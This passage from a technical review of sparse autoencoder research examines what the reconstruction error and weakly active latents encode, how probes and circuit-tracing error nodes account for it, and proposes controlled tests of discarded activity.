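Researchers can also add part of the error vector directly to the reconstruction, bypassing the latents. Engels and colleagues tested this with the linear and nonlinear errors of SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They measured the share of the added loss that each part removed and compared it with the part's size, measured by both its length and the variance it explained.

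Both parts reduced the loss roughly in proportion to their size. The linear error may have reduced it slightly more than its size predicted, possibly because the linear prediction points partly along the original activation, so adding it also lengthens a reconstruction that is too short.

This result makes it unlikely that either part is harmless noise. But weak activity can fall into both parts, so the experiment cannot show how much of the recovery comes from it. Adding an error back also restores real features the SAE dropped while cancelling false ones it reported, so the drop in loss could come from either change. For example, if an SAE drops a real feature of strength 0.4 and reports a false one at 0.3, the error vector contains +0.4 of the real feature and −0.3 of the false one.

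### Choosing latents by their effect

All the methods so far choose latents by their strength or by how well they fit the activation. If some weak features have large effects, choosing latents partly by their effects should do less damage with the same number of latents. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) first checked whether the size of a change to an activation predicts its effect. They added random vectors to language model activations and found only a weak correlation between a vector's length and the change in loss. Vectors of the same length could differ in effect by as much as a factor of 1,000, depending on their direction. The gradient of the loss was generally a better predictor, especially for short vectors and in later layers.

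They then changed the TopK rule so that it ranks latents by

score_i = z_i · (1 + β · |d_i · ∇L|),

where z_i is the latent's reading, d_i its decoder direction and ∇L the gradient of the model's loss at that activation. They set β to 100,000. Suppose one latent reads 0.8 but the loss has no slope along its direction, and another reads 0.3 with a slope of 0.00002. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.9, so the weaker latent ranks higher. If it makes the cut, it keeps its reading of 0.3.

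In GPT-2 small, SAEs with this rule had about the same squared error as ordinary TopK SAEs at equal L0 but added slightly less loss, with a clearer advantage when more latents were active. Selecting latents by activation strength alone is therefore not the best criterion, though the gain was modest. The gain may also overstate the rule's value, because the gradient comes from a loss that depends on the true next token, which the model does not have when it makes its prediction. Taking the absolute value hides whether a latent helps or hurts, but the rule still uses how much the latent matters for that token.

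End-to-end SAEs, also from 2024, are trained to minimize the change they cause in the model's output, measured by KL divergence. According to Olmo and colleagues, the latents of these SAEs seem to influence the model's output less than those of standard SAEs. Lee and Heimersheim suggested that end-to-end SAEs may achieve a low KL divergence partly by using directions outside the region where activations normally lie. If so, an SAE could preserve the model's predictions without keeping the features the model itself uses.

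More recent work shows that strength can poorly predict effect even among active latents. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied SAEs with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, and the model must give the label for the set that appears in a new list. They found nine latents in a TopK SAE that were active on at least 90% of the examples. Removing these nine cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model had answered correctly. Removing nine other latents with similar frequency and average strength left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 such sets. They kept the SAE's error term in place throughout, so only the removed latents could account for the difference.

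The effect of a latent also depends on the context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many prompts and compared the changes in the model's output scores. Of the 1,167 latents they had linked to facts about cities and countries in the TopK SAE, only 14 changed the scores in a consistent direction. Averaging the score changes from a restoration over many prompts could therefore hide real effects that cancel out. KL divergence avoids this problem because it can't be negative.

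### When restoration makes predictions worse

In Engels and colleagues' experiments, adding parts of the error back improved the model's predictions. *ScopeSAE* reports a case where adding the error back made them worse. It trains one TopK SAE on activations from layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. For each token, it uses gradients to estimate which layer's activation contributes most to predicting the next token. It then replaces that activation with the SAE's reconstruction and lets the model compute the token's activations in the other layers as usual. With 64 active latents, the loss is 0.20 nats lower than the unmodified model's, so adding the full error back, which restores the original activation, raises the loss by that amount.

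To explain the improvement, *ScopeSAE* splits the SAE's error into a part parallel to the gradient of the log-probability of the true next token and a part perpendicular to it. The loss was 3.778 with the reconstruction alone. Adding the parallel part lowered it to 3.667, while adding the perpendicular part instead raised it to 4.108. This is the paper's main evidence for its explanation that the discarded activity does not help the prediction.

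Much of this rise of 0.33 occurs because the starting loss is lower than the original activation's. Adding both parts restores the original activation, which has a loss of about 3.98 if all the figures come from the same text, so putting back nearly everything must raise the loss by about 0.20. The other 0.13 comes from leaving out the parallel part, which helps the prediction.

The method uses the true next token to choose a layer, but this does not explain the improvement. When the researchers retrained the SAE with layers chosen according to the model's own most likely token, the loss still fell by 0.206 nats, compared with 0.197 for the original rule. When they applied the original rule to ordinary SAEs, each trained on a single layer, the loss rose by 0.081 nats. The figures for the two parts of the error do still depend on knowing the true token, because the split uses that token's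 gradient.

The perpendicular part also matters to the model. It changed the loss by 0.33 nats, so the later layers clearly react to it. The gradient does not capture this effect because it describes only very small changes, for which a perpendicular component does not change the log-probability of the true token.

The activity that the SAE discards may mainly make the model less confident. With the reconstruction, the loss fell by 0.44 nats on tokens where the model's top guess was right and rose by 0.14 nats where it was wrong. More confident predictions would produce this pattern. Combining these changes with the overall change gives a top-guess accuracy of 59%. Yet a loss of 3.98 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric-mean probability of only 2%. If the accuracy and the loss describe the same text, the model was probably underconfident, and greater confidence would have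 lowered its loss even if the SAE had removed something useful.

In a further experiment, the researchers froze the encoder, so the same latents stayed active, and retrained the decoder to match the original model's predictions as well as its activations. The KL divergence fell by 80%, from 495 to 98, and the improvement in loss disappeared. (These KL values are probably totals for passages of 512 tokens, which would make 495 about 0.97 nats per token.) Retraining the decoder therefore reversed most of the change in the model's predictions without restoring any discarded latents.

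### A direct test of weak readings

No published study appears to have readmitted weak latents to a fixed SAE, refitted their values and compared the result with suitable controls. Gao and colleagues varied k after training, but a larger k can also let in false readings, so changing k alone cannot show whether the discarded activity matters. There should be enough weak readings to test. *Beyond a Bag of Features* examined latents that had been active and then dropped out, and found that typically only 10% to 20% of them had clearly negative readings. A larger share had readings within one threshold of zero. That range includes small negative values, so lowering the threshold would readmit only some of these latents.

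The test could run as follows.

1. Choose an SAE whose L0 is not so low that its latents blend several features, and freeze all its weights.
2. Refit the values of the latents that are already active, so that correcting shrinkage does not count as restoring weak activity. Call the remaining error e.
3. Lower every threshold by half, or raise k from 64 to 128. Collect the directions of the newly active latents in a matrix D_W.
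4. Find the non-negative values a that minimise ‖e − D_W a‖², keeping the other latents fixed. Raw readings would overshoot. The weak component is w = D_W a.
5. Add w to the reconstruction and measure how much the KL divergence falls. Separately, subtract w from the original activation and measure how much the KL divergence rises.

Subtracting w from the original activation tests the weak activity without the SAE's other errors. Adding w to the SAE's reconstruction tests whether the weak activity helps when those errors are present. The results can differ because of activation plateaus, which are regions where small changes to an activation have little effect on the model's output. The original activation may lie so far inside a plateau that removing w changes nothing, even though restoring w to the reconstruction helps.

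Refitted random directions also reduce the squared error, and they reduce it much more when they are selected from a large set. In 2,304 dimensions, 64 random directions capture about 3% of an arbitrary error, but the 64 out of 16,384 that best match the error capture about 20%. Any control dictionary must therefore go through the same selection and refitting as the real one.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a practical reason for such controls. SAEs with a frozen random encoder or decoder did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on loss and KL divergence. Evidently, directions that do not correspond to features can restore much of a model's performance.

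Each control in the table replaces w with something else and tests a different explanation for the recovery.

| Added instead of w | What it would mean if the model recovered equally well |
|---|---|
| A random vector of the same length | The direction of w does not matter |
| A fraction of the whole error that removes as much squared error as w | Weak activity matters about as much as the rest of the error |
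| Latents that were weakly active on an unrelated token, refitted | The gain does not depend on which features are present |
| Latents from a randomly rotated dictionary, selected and refitted in the same way | The learned directions are no better than arbitrary ones |

If restoring w removes 20% of the squared error, the second control adds back 10.6% of e, which removes the same amount because (1 − 0.106)² is about 0.8. As long as the error is small, this control should lower the KL divergence by about 20% too. If restoring w lowers it by 50%, the model is much more sensitive to the weak activity than to the rest of the error.

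The latents from unrelated tokens should match the readmitted ones in frequency and typical strength, as in the experiment by Hoang and colleagues. They will usually remove less squared error than w does, which would give w an unfair advantage, so the researcher should keep adding such latents until the amounts are equal.

Repeating the test at several thresholds would show how weak activity can be and still be useful. As the threshold falls, a larger share of the restored readings should be interference, and the advantage over the controls should shrink. If latents with readings between θ/2 and θ do better than their controls but those with readings below θ/2 do not, the SAE's threshold is too high for this model by about a factor of two. A clear advantage would show that later layers use activity along these directions, but not that a weak reading means the same thing as a strong one.

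## Finding out what the discarded activity encodes

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at text on which it is strongly active. They cannot inspect its discarded activity in the same way, because the SAE sets it to zero. The closest evidence comes from latents that are only just active.

### Weak activations that survive

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how well an evaluator can recognise what a latent responds to at different activation strengths. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and sorted each latent's activations into deciles by strength. In each trial, the evaluator sees five text excerpts and has to pick the intruder. Four excerpts come from the same decile and have the active tokens highlighted. The latent is inactive on the intruder, which has random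 tokens highlighted instead. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

Human evaluators picked the intruder correctly in 65% of trials across 56 latents, and in 78% of trials with the strongest activations. A language model's scores on the same task correlated closely with the human scores. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the lowest, but even in the lowest it was well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% at low activation strength. If an evaluator either recognises the intruder or guesses, 75% accuracy means recognising it in about 69% of trials. However, Paulo and Belrose grouped latents by their average accuracy over all deciles, so good accuracy at low strength helped a latent get into the top group.

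In a second test, all five excerpts activated the latent, and the intruder came from a different decile. If a latent stood for a property that is either present or absent, accuracy should be close to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among four of the strongest excerpts 51% of the time, but found a strong intruder among weak excerpts only about 13% of the time. If the property were graded, such as mild to strong sentiment, the two tasks should have been about equally hard.

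One explanation is that a latent's strong activations resemble each other and its weak ones do not. A weak excerpt then stands out among strong ones, but a strong excerpt may not stand out among four weak ones, because any of those may look odder. The weak activations would then be a mixture of real weak instances of the feature and false readings caused by interference.

All of these activations ranked among the top 32 on their token, so the results don't directly cover discarded readings. The same task could test those readings with four excerpts on which the latent's pre-activation falls just short of the cut-off, and an intruder on which it has a typical value for unrelated text. If evaluators still found the intruder, the discarded readings would carry some of the latent's usual meaning.

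### Latents that drop out

*Beyond a Bag of Features* tracks latents as they go from active to inactive. The researchers put a noun into a fixed sentence, such as "This is a shovel", recorded which latents were active on the noun, and then added up to five compatible adjectives. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents switched off. One would expect them to stay active while latents for the adjectives joined them, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The share that switched off rose with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

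A TopK SAE has to lose some latents in this test, because every newly active latent displaces another. JumpReLU SAEs don't fix the number of active latents per token, but they lost latents too. In toy models with known features, when the researchers combined two features, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the latents for both, so adding features together doesn't inevitably cause these losses.

The researchers then applied the same SAE to earlier layers to see whether the lost latents had been active there. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% had been. The researchers classified these latents' pre-activations at the noun as near zero if they fell between −θ and θ, and as negative if they fell below −θ. For JumpReLU SAEs, θ is the latent's learned threshold, and for other types they set it to 0.1. About 80% were near zero. If a layer lost 40% of the noun's latents and 60% of those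 had been active in earlier layers, the near-zero group would make up about 19% of the noun's latents.

The near-zero band is wide. If θ is 2, readings of 1.9 and −1.9 both fall inside it, although only the first suggests that the feature is still present. A latent that drops from 2.1 to 1.9 counts as lost, and so does one that drops from 10 to 0. Many latents whose features are completely absent probably have readings in this band too. It would be more informative to compare a lost latent's reading on "yellow shovel" with its readings on nouns that never activate it. If the "yellow shovel" reading is consistently higher, the feature is probably still weakly present.

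The researchers considered two other explanations for the losses. They argue that the first, interference from the adjective, is unlikely to explain the number and pattern of the losses. The second is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. SAEs with a Matryoshka loss, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size to reduce absorption, showed similar trends. The lost latents had slightly lower automated interpretability scores than those that stayed active.

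This evidence is correlational. Readings fall when adjectives appear, but the study did not restore the lost latents to check whether the model's output changes. The model may already have used the property in an earlier layer, in which case losing it at the noun would do no harm. The upstream check is also rough, because activations differ in length between layers and a threshold learned at one layer may not suit another.

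### Training an SAE on the error

Engels and colleagues looked for features in the error of an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A linear map of the activation predicts about half of this error. They trained one new SAE on this linear part and another on the nonlinear remainder, using about 100 million tokens. The first left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the second left 59%. SAEs trained on the original activations in this part of the model leave only about 20% unexplained, so a sparse code fits either part of the error much less well than it fits the activations.

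To compare the new latents, Engels and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from the excerpts that activated it most strongly, then use only that description to predict whether the latent was active on other excerpts. Across 1,000 random latents from each SAE, those from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher than those from the nonlinear error in every decile of activation strength. In a separate test on 329 SAEs, a linear probe predicted the squared length of the linear error better than that of the nonlinear error, as one would expect if the linear error contained more features with nearly perpendicular directions.

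The comparison suggests a difference in degree. The second SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, and its latents were only slightly harder to describe. This is consistent with some weak feature activity ending up in the nonlinear part. But interpretable latents are weak evidence that a model represents the corresponding features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) cites a study in which SAEs trained on random models also produced interpretable latents.

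Explained variance is also a poor guide to whether latents match features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on synthetic data with known features. Three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

Researchers could learn more about weak activity from an SAE trained on the error if they compared its latents with those in the original dictionary. If a new latent has almost the same direction as an original one and is active mainly on tokens where the original is inactive, it probably represents activity that the original SAE discarded. If it is active mainly on tokens where the original is also active, shrinkage is the more likely explanation. A new latent that matches nothing in the original dictionary may represent a missing feature.

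### Signals present on many tokens

Some signals may be hard for SAEs to represent because they are present on a large share of tokens. Most SAEs have a few dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers were unsure whether these were artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations.

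Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers the two ends of one line. Sun and colleagues assigned functions to some of them, mostly in SAEs for the same model.

| Type of dense latent | What it appears to track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size |
| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Steering along the direction changes the topic of the output |
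| Nullspace | How uncertain the model's prediction is | Removing the direction changes the uncertainty |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 most affected tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Word class predicts when the latent is active |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

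These types cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

The strongest evidence for a function in the model comes from interventions. Removing one nullspace direction changed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, much more than removing the directions of randomly chosen latents did. Freezing the scaling factor of the model's normalisation step reduced the effect, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence by changing how much this step rescales the activation.

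For the context-binding latents, another language model judged whether steering had moved the text towards examples that activate the latent. On the best latent pairs, 2% to 5% of judgments were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The same direction thus seems to stand for different topics in different texts, so a fixed label would be misleading even for strong activations.

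The position latents are the most relevant to weak readings. Sun and colleagues measured them by projecting the activation onto the latent's direction, whether or not the result exceeded the threshold, because they expected the direction to encode position at any strength. If two opposite latents cover the start and end of a range, both may be inactive near the middle, where a weak reading would still be a real value of position. The reported correlations cover all tokens, so they don't show how much information the projection carries when both latents are inactive. Repeating the calculation on only those tokens would show this.

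Some training methods may move dense signals into the error. The usual penalty on the number of active latents is the same for one latent active on 10% of tokens as for 100 latents each active on 0.1%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind, added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency. This term removed most latents active on more than about 10% of tokens, with only a small loss in reconstruction. If the model uses dense signals such as position or confidence, an SAE trained this way must spread them over rarer latents or leave them in the error. A useful signal could therefore be lost even if reconstruction error rises only slightly.

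### Comparing probes before and after the SAE

Researchers train linear probes directly on a known property, so the probes can find lost information even when no latent has a suitable label. The meaning of a good score depends on the probe's input.

| Input to the probe | What a good score on new examples means |
|---|---|
| Original activation | The property is linearly readable before the SAE |
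| Reconstruction | The property survives the SAE, perhaps spread over many latents |
| A few latents | Those latents carry the property |
| Error term | The error carries the property, but the reconstruction may carry it too |

Smith and colleagues made the first three comparisons for harmful intent, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, then tested the probes on prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training set. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The probe on the original activations reached about 0.999 on the test prompts.

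Probes on the reconstruction performed 0.0018 worse on familiar types of prompt and 0.048 worse on unfamiliar ones. If these differences are in AUROC, the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about 0.1% to about 5% on unfamiliar prompts. The error therefore contains information that helps the probe generalise. After the SAE was briefly trained further on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039. Missing chat features are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though longer training might have reduced it further. The comparison does not show whether the useful information in the error comes from weak feature activity, dense components or other missing features.

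A probe on the best single latent did worse than the activation probe. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but still transferred less well to unfamiliar ones than the activation probe did. Smith and colleagues had expected probes on latents to transfer better, since a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

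Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments do not test whether an SAE's decomposition is complete. Even if an SAE lost nothing and every latent were understandable, a probe limited to a few latents might not generalise better than one with access to the whole activation. The objection holds for the latent probes, because harmful intent may depend on many features. It applies less to the reconstruction probe, which can combine everything the SAE kept.

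Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising grammatical sentences and identifying front-page headlines. Probes on latents beat the best activation-based method in only 2.2% of cases. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, but dictionary width hardly mattered. This could be because SAEs with a low L0 discard useful weak activity that wider dictionaries can't recover, or because their latents are blended.

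One of their latents responds to the phrase "living room" and identifies English sentences containing it with an AUROC of 0.99. On sentences translated into French, its AUROC falls to 0.64, and it is inactive on the French phrase. The model may represent the phrase with a different feature in French, or with the same feature at a strength below the threshold. Comparing the latent's pre-activation on the French phrase with its pre-activations on other French phrases could help distinguish these possibilities.

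A single latent carries less information than the whole activation, but it can still be the better detector when the training labels are unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on a benchmark of grammatical sentences that contained many wrong labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a classifier using a single latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than a probe on the whole activation did.

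*SynthSAEBench* (2026) repeats the comparison on artificial activations with known features, so wrong labels cannot explain the result. It scores detection by F1, which is high only when a detector finds most instances and raises few false alarms. Probes on the activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Training on labelled data gave the probes an advantage, but their scores show that the activations contained enough information to detect these features more accurately than the SAE did.

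### When a latent fails but nothing is missing

A property can be hard to read from any single latent even when the autoencoder preserves it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder directions. Rotating the directions within the space they span changes every latent's value but leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

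Take two latents with values z₁ and z₂, where z₁ is the property of interest and z₂ is unrelated to it but varies by the same amount. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new latents are

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new latent explains only half the variance of the property, although a probe that uses both recovers it exactly. The gap between a probe on single latents and a probe on the activation therefore includes both information the SAE lost and information it spread across latents. Something similar may be happening in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), where a probe on the full representation predicted errors in estimated particle directions with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent met the study's criteria for the same task.

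The reconstruction probe avoids this problem. A probe on the error is harder to interpret, because uniform shrinkage leaves a scaled-down copy of the activation in the error. The probe could then recover every property even if the SAE has only shortened the activation. A good score on the error is evidence of lost information only if the probe on the reconstruction does worse than the probe on the original activation.

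Probing the pre-activations comes closer to testing discarded readings. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) does this because its SAEs zero all but 64 latents per token. But the pre-activations are a linear function of the activation. If the encoder matrix has full column rank, a linear probe on all of them can learn the same predictions as one on the activation itself, so its success would not be evidence about weak features in particular.

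A probe for weak activity alone would have to use only the latents that are silent on each token. Projections of the error term onto those latents' directions would be better inputs than the raw readings, which contain more interference from strong features. These projections could be added to a probe on the reconstruction, and the gain compared with the gain from using the same number of random directions. The comparison would show whether the silent latents' directions hold extra information in an accessible form.

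### The same error can preserve different information

Reconstruction error cannot show which properties a probe can still read from the reconstruction. Suppose activations contain two perpendicular features that vary by the same amount, and one SAE keeps only the first while another keeps only the second. Both have the same squared error and the same L0, but a probe for the first feature works only on the first SAE's reconstruction. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves a general version of this for ridge regression, a form of linear prediction that penalises large weights.

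Deshpande also works out how much it costs to omit a direction from a set of activations when the limit is on the number of directions and not on sparsity. Let s be the total squared strength along the direction and r the strength of the ridge penalty, in the same units. The costs are

squared-error cost = s and readout cost = (s/(s + r))².

With r = 1, omitting a direction with s = 100 adds 100 to the squared error, and omitting one with s = 1 adds 1. The corresponding readout losses are 0.98 and 0.25. The weak direction therefore matters a hundredth as much as the strong one by squared error, but about a quarter as much by readout loss. Minimizing either measure still means dropping the weakest direction first, unless some properties count for more than others. But omitting a weak direction can make a property much harder to read while adding comparatively little squared error.

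Deshpande trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra loss that compares what linear readouts predict from the original activations with what they predict from the reconstructions. The readouts predict random targets, so training requires no labels. In three paired runs, the extra loss reduced the average distortion of the readouts by 10.6% to 11.4%, while the reconstruction error hardly changed. The new SAE was clearly better for 67% to 69% of random targets, and the ordinary one was clearly better for 9% to 10%.

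Better readouts did not produce more informative individual latents. On Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents had an AUROC about 0.004 lower with the new SAE. That comparison used only one pair of SAEs, but it is another reason to test the reconstruction and the latents separately.

### Whether the model uses the information

Good probe scores on a reconstruction do not guarantee that the model can use it, because researchers fit a new probe to each representation while the model's later layers keep their original weights. If an SAE rotated every reconstruction in the same way, a new probe could learn the rotated directions and lose no accuracy. The later layers' weights would still be fitted to the old directions, so the model's predictions could fail completely.

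Deshpande tested this by running GPT-2 small with each SAE's reconstructions. On ordinary web text, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 1% to 3% lower with the new SAEs. On a task where the model must choose the correct one of two names, accuracy with the new SAEs was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. The new SAEs thus preserved more readable information on average but less of what the model needed for this task.

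A probe can also detect a property that doesn't affect the model's output. Harmful intent, for example, may be detectable along many directions, and a probe can use one that doesn't affect the later layers. Showing that the model uses the property requires changing the activation along the probe's direction and measuring the effect.

For weak activity, a researcher could start from the restoration test, which adds a refitted weak component w to the reconstruction. Let p be the unit vector along which a probe finds the property in w. The researcher would run the model once with all of w restored and once with w − (p·w)p, which omits only the part along p. The difference between the two outputs measures how much the model uses that part. As a control, the researcher would remove equally long parts of w along other directions.

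The outcome measure should match the property. For harmful intent, it could be the probability that the model refuses the request. If the part of w along p makes up only 1% of w's squared length, removing it may barely change the average KL divergence over ordinary text, even if the model's refusals depend on it.

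## Accounting for the error in circuits and claims of completeness

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. Most researchers who build circuits from SAE latents keep the error term as an error node, a component that has an effect but no interpretation, because dropping it would leave them studying a damaged model. The latents and the error add up to the original activation, so the model's output does not change. But part of the behaviour's cause remains unexplained, including any weak feature activity that the SAE discarded.

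### An effect split 70 to 30

Suppose a model's logit (the score it converts into a probability) is 10 higher for "are" than for "is", and a researcher traces 7 of that difference to latents and 3 to an error node. The circuit reproduces the full difference as long as it includes the error node. If the node is removed, the difference falls to 7 and the model still picks "are". A researcher who checked only for an exact match or the correct answer would miss that 30% of the difference is unexplained.

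The 3 logits could come from ten weak features that contribute 0.3 each, or from one missing feature. They could also be the sum of +5 from one error node and −2 from another. In that case, the latents account for 70% of the net effect (7 out of 10), but only half of the total influence, which counts every contribution as positive (7 out of 14). The usual scores for circuits use total influence.

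A 70/30 split also assumes that the contributions of the latents and the error node add up. If contributions of 7 and 3 feed a neuron that subtracts 9 from its input and outputs zero for any negative result, the neuron outputs 1 when both are present and 0 when either is missing. Removing either the latents or the error node then eliminates the whole effect.

Researchers could divide the error node further to measure how much of its effect comes from weak activity. Many circuit methods compute a node's direct effect by multiplying its vector by a fixed gradient, so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. The error node's direct effect is therefore the effect of w, the refitted weak component from the restoration test, plus the effect of the remaining error. If w contributes 2 of the error node's 3 logits, weak activity accounts for 20% of the preference. The circuit studies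 below treat the error node as a single unit, so they measure only the whole error's effect.

### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. The SAEs' errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance. For each latent and error node, they used gradients to estimate how much the model's choice of verb would change if that node took its value from a matching sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural. They kept the nodes with large effects and set all others to their average values.

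They scored a circuit C by its faithfulness,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average preference for the correct verb, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes gave a faithfulness above one half. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that any circuit could reach. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did less damage. A likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers computed, whereas an attention or MLP error affects only what one component adds.

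In the opposite test, ablating a few latents eliminated performance on the task, even with every error node in place. The residual-stream errors were therefore necessary for the task but not sufficient. They might carry general context that the model needs for any prediction, or part of the information about the subject's number. The SAEs were also trained with an L1 penalty, so some of the damage from removing the errors may come from shrinkage rather than from lost weak features.

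The circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted by hand for one type of sentence had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Larger circuits were more faithful, but people would have had to label many more nodes to understand them.

### Completeness and replacement scores

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues applied error nodes to larger models at Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. In the cross-layer version, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

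Ameisen and colleagues first replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions, without restoring the error. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, and the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of them. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls a model with these replacements a full replacement model. A *local* replacement model adds back the exact error for one prompt, so it matches the original output on that prompt however poor the transcoder is. Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors in theirs.

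The attribution graph drawn from the local model is a network of latents, input tokens, error nodes and outputs, connected by their direct effects. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces a cause back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

Two scores measure how much of such a graph runs through error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of each node's input that comes from latents or input tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of the input tokens' influence on the output that travels along paths that contain no error nodes.

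The completeness score can be much higher than the share of influence that can be traced back to the input tokens. Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from latents, these get 70% of theirs from earlier latents, and those get 70% of theirs from the tokens. Every node has a 70% share, so the completeness score is 0.7. But only 0.7³ ≈ 34% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the tokens.

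For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reported a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If each step kept a share equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores would be 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the reported values.

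Some graphs consist mostly of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the latents related to refusal.

### More active latents, higher scores

Influence moves from error nodes to latents when more latents are active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, the JumpReLU transcoder had the worst FVU of the designs compared but the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to the transcoder's larger budget of 452 active latents per token, compared with 360. The best design spread a budget of 360 across layers as needed and beat JumpReLU on both scores, so the number of active latents is not the only factor.

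A 2025 review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes two ways to make a graph sparse. Researchers can train the transcoder with few active latents, or train it with more and then remove the nodes that have little influence on the output. For a given final size, the best graphs came from transcoders with roughly five to ten times as many active latents as the researchers wanted to keep.

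This result is indirect evidence that strength is a poor criterion for discarding activity. A sparse transcoder drops weak latents before anyone knows their effect, while pruning drops latents whose effect on the output is small. The result does not isolate the effect of weak activations, because transcoders trained with different budgets also learn different latents. A higher score also does not show that the additional latents are meaningful, and Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations often mix unrelated meanings.

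Pruning also changes what counts as error. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. Reducing one graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence. The unexplained share of a pruned graph can therefore include labeled latents that the researchers removed to keep the graph readable.

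### What holding the error fixed assumes

A fixed error node keeps its value when a researcher changes something earlier in the graph, but the real error depends on the activation and would usually change too. In the "are" example, suppressing an early latent for plural subjects might reduce the later latents' contribution from 7 to 2. The graph would add the fixed error of 3 and predict a preference of 5. If the error also carried information about the plural subject, its contribution might fall to 1, and the real preference would be 3.

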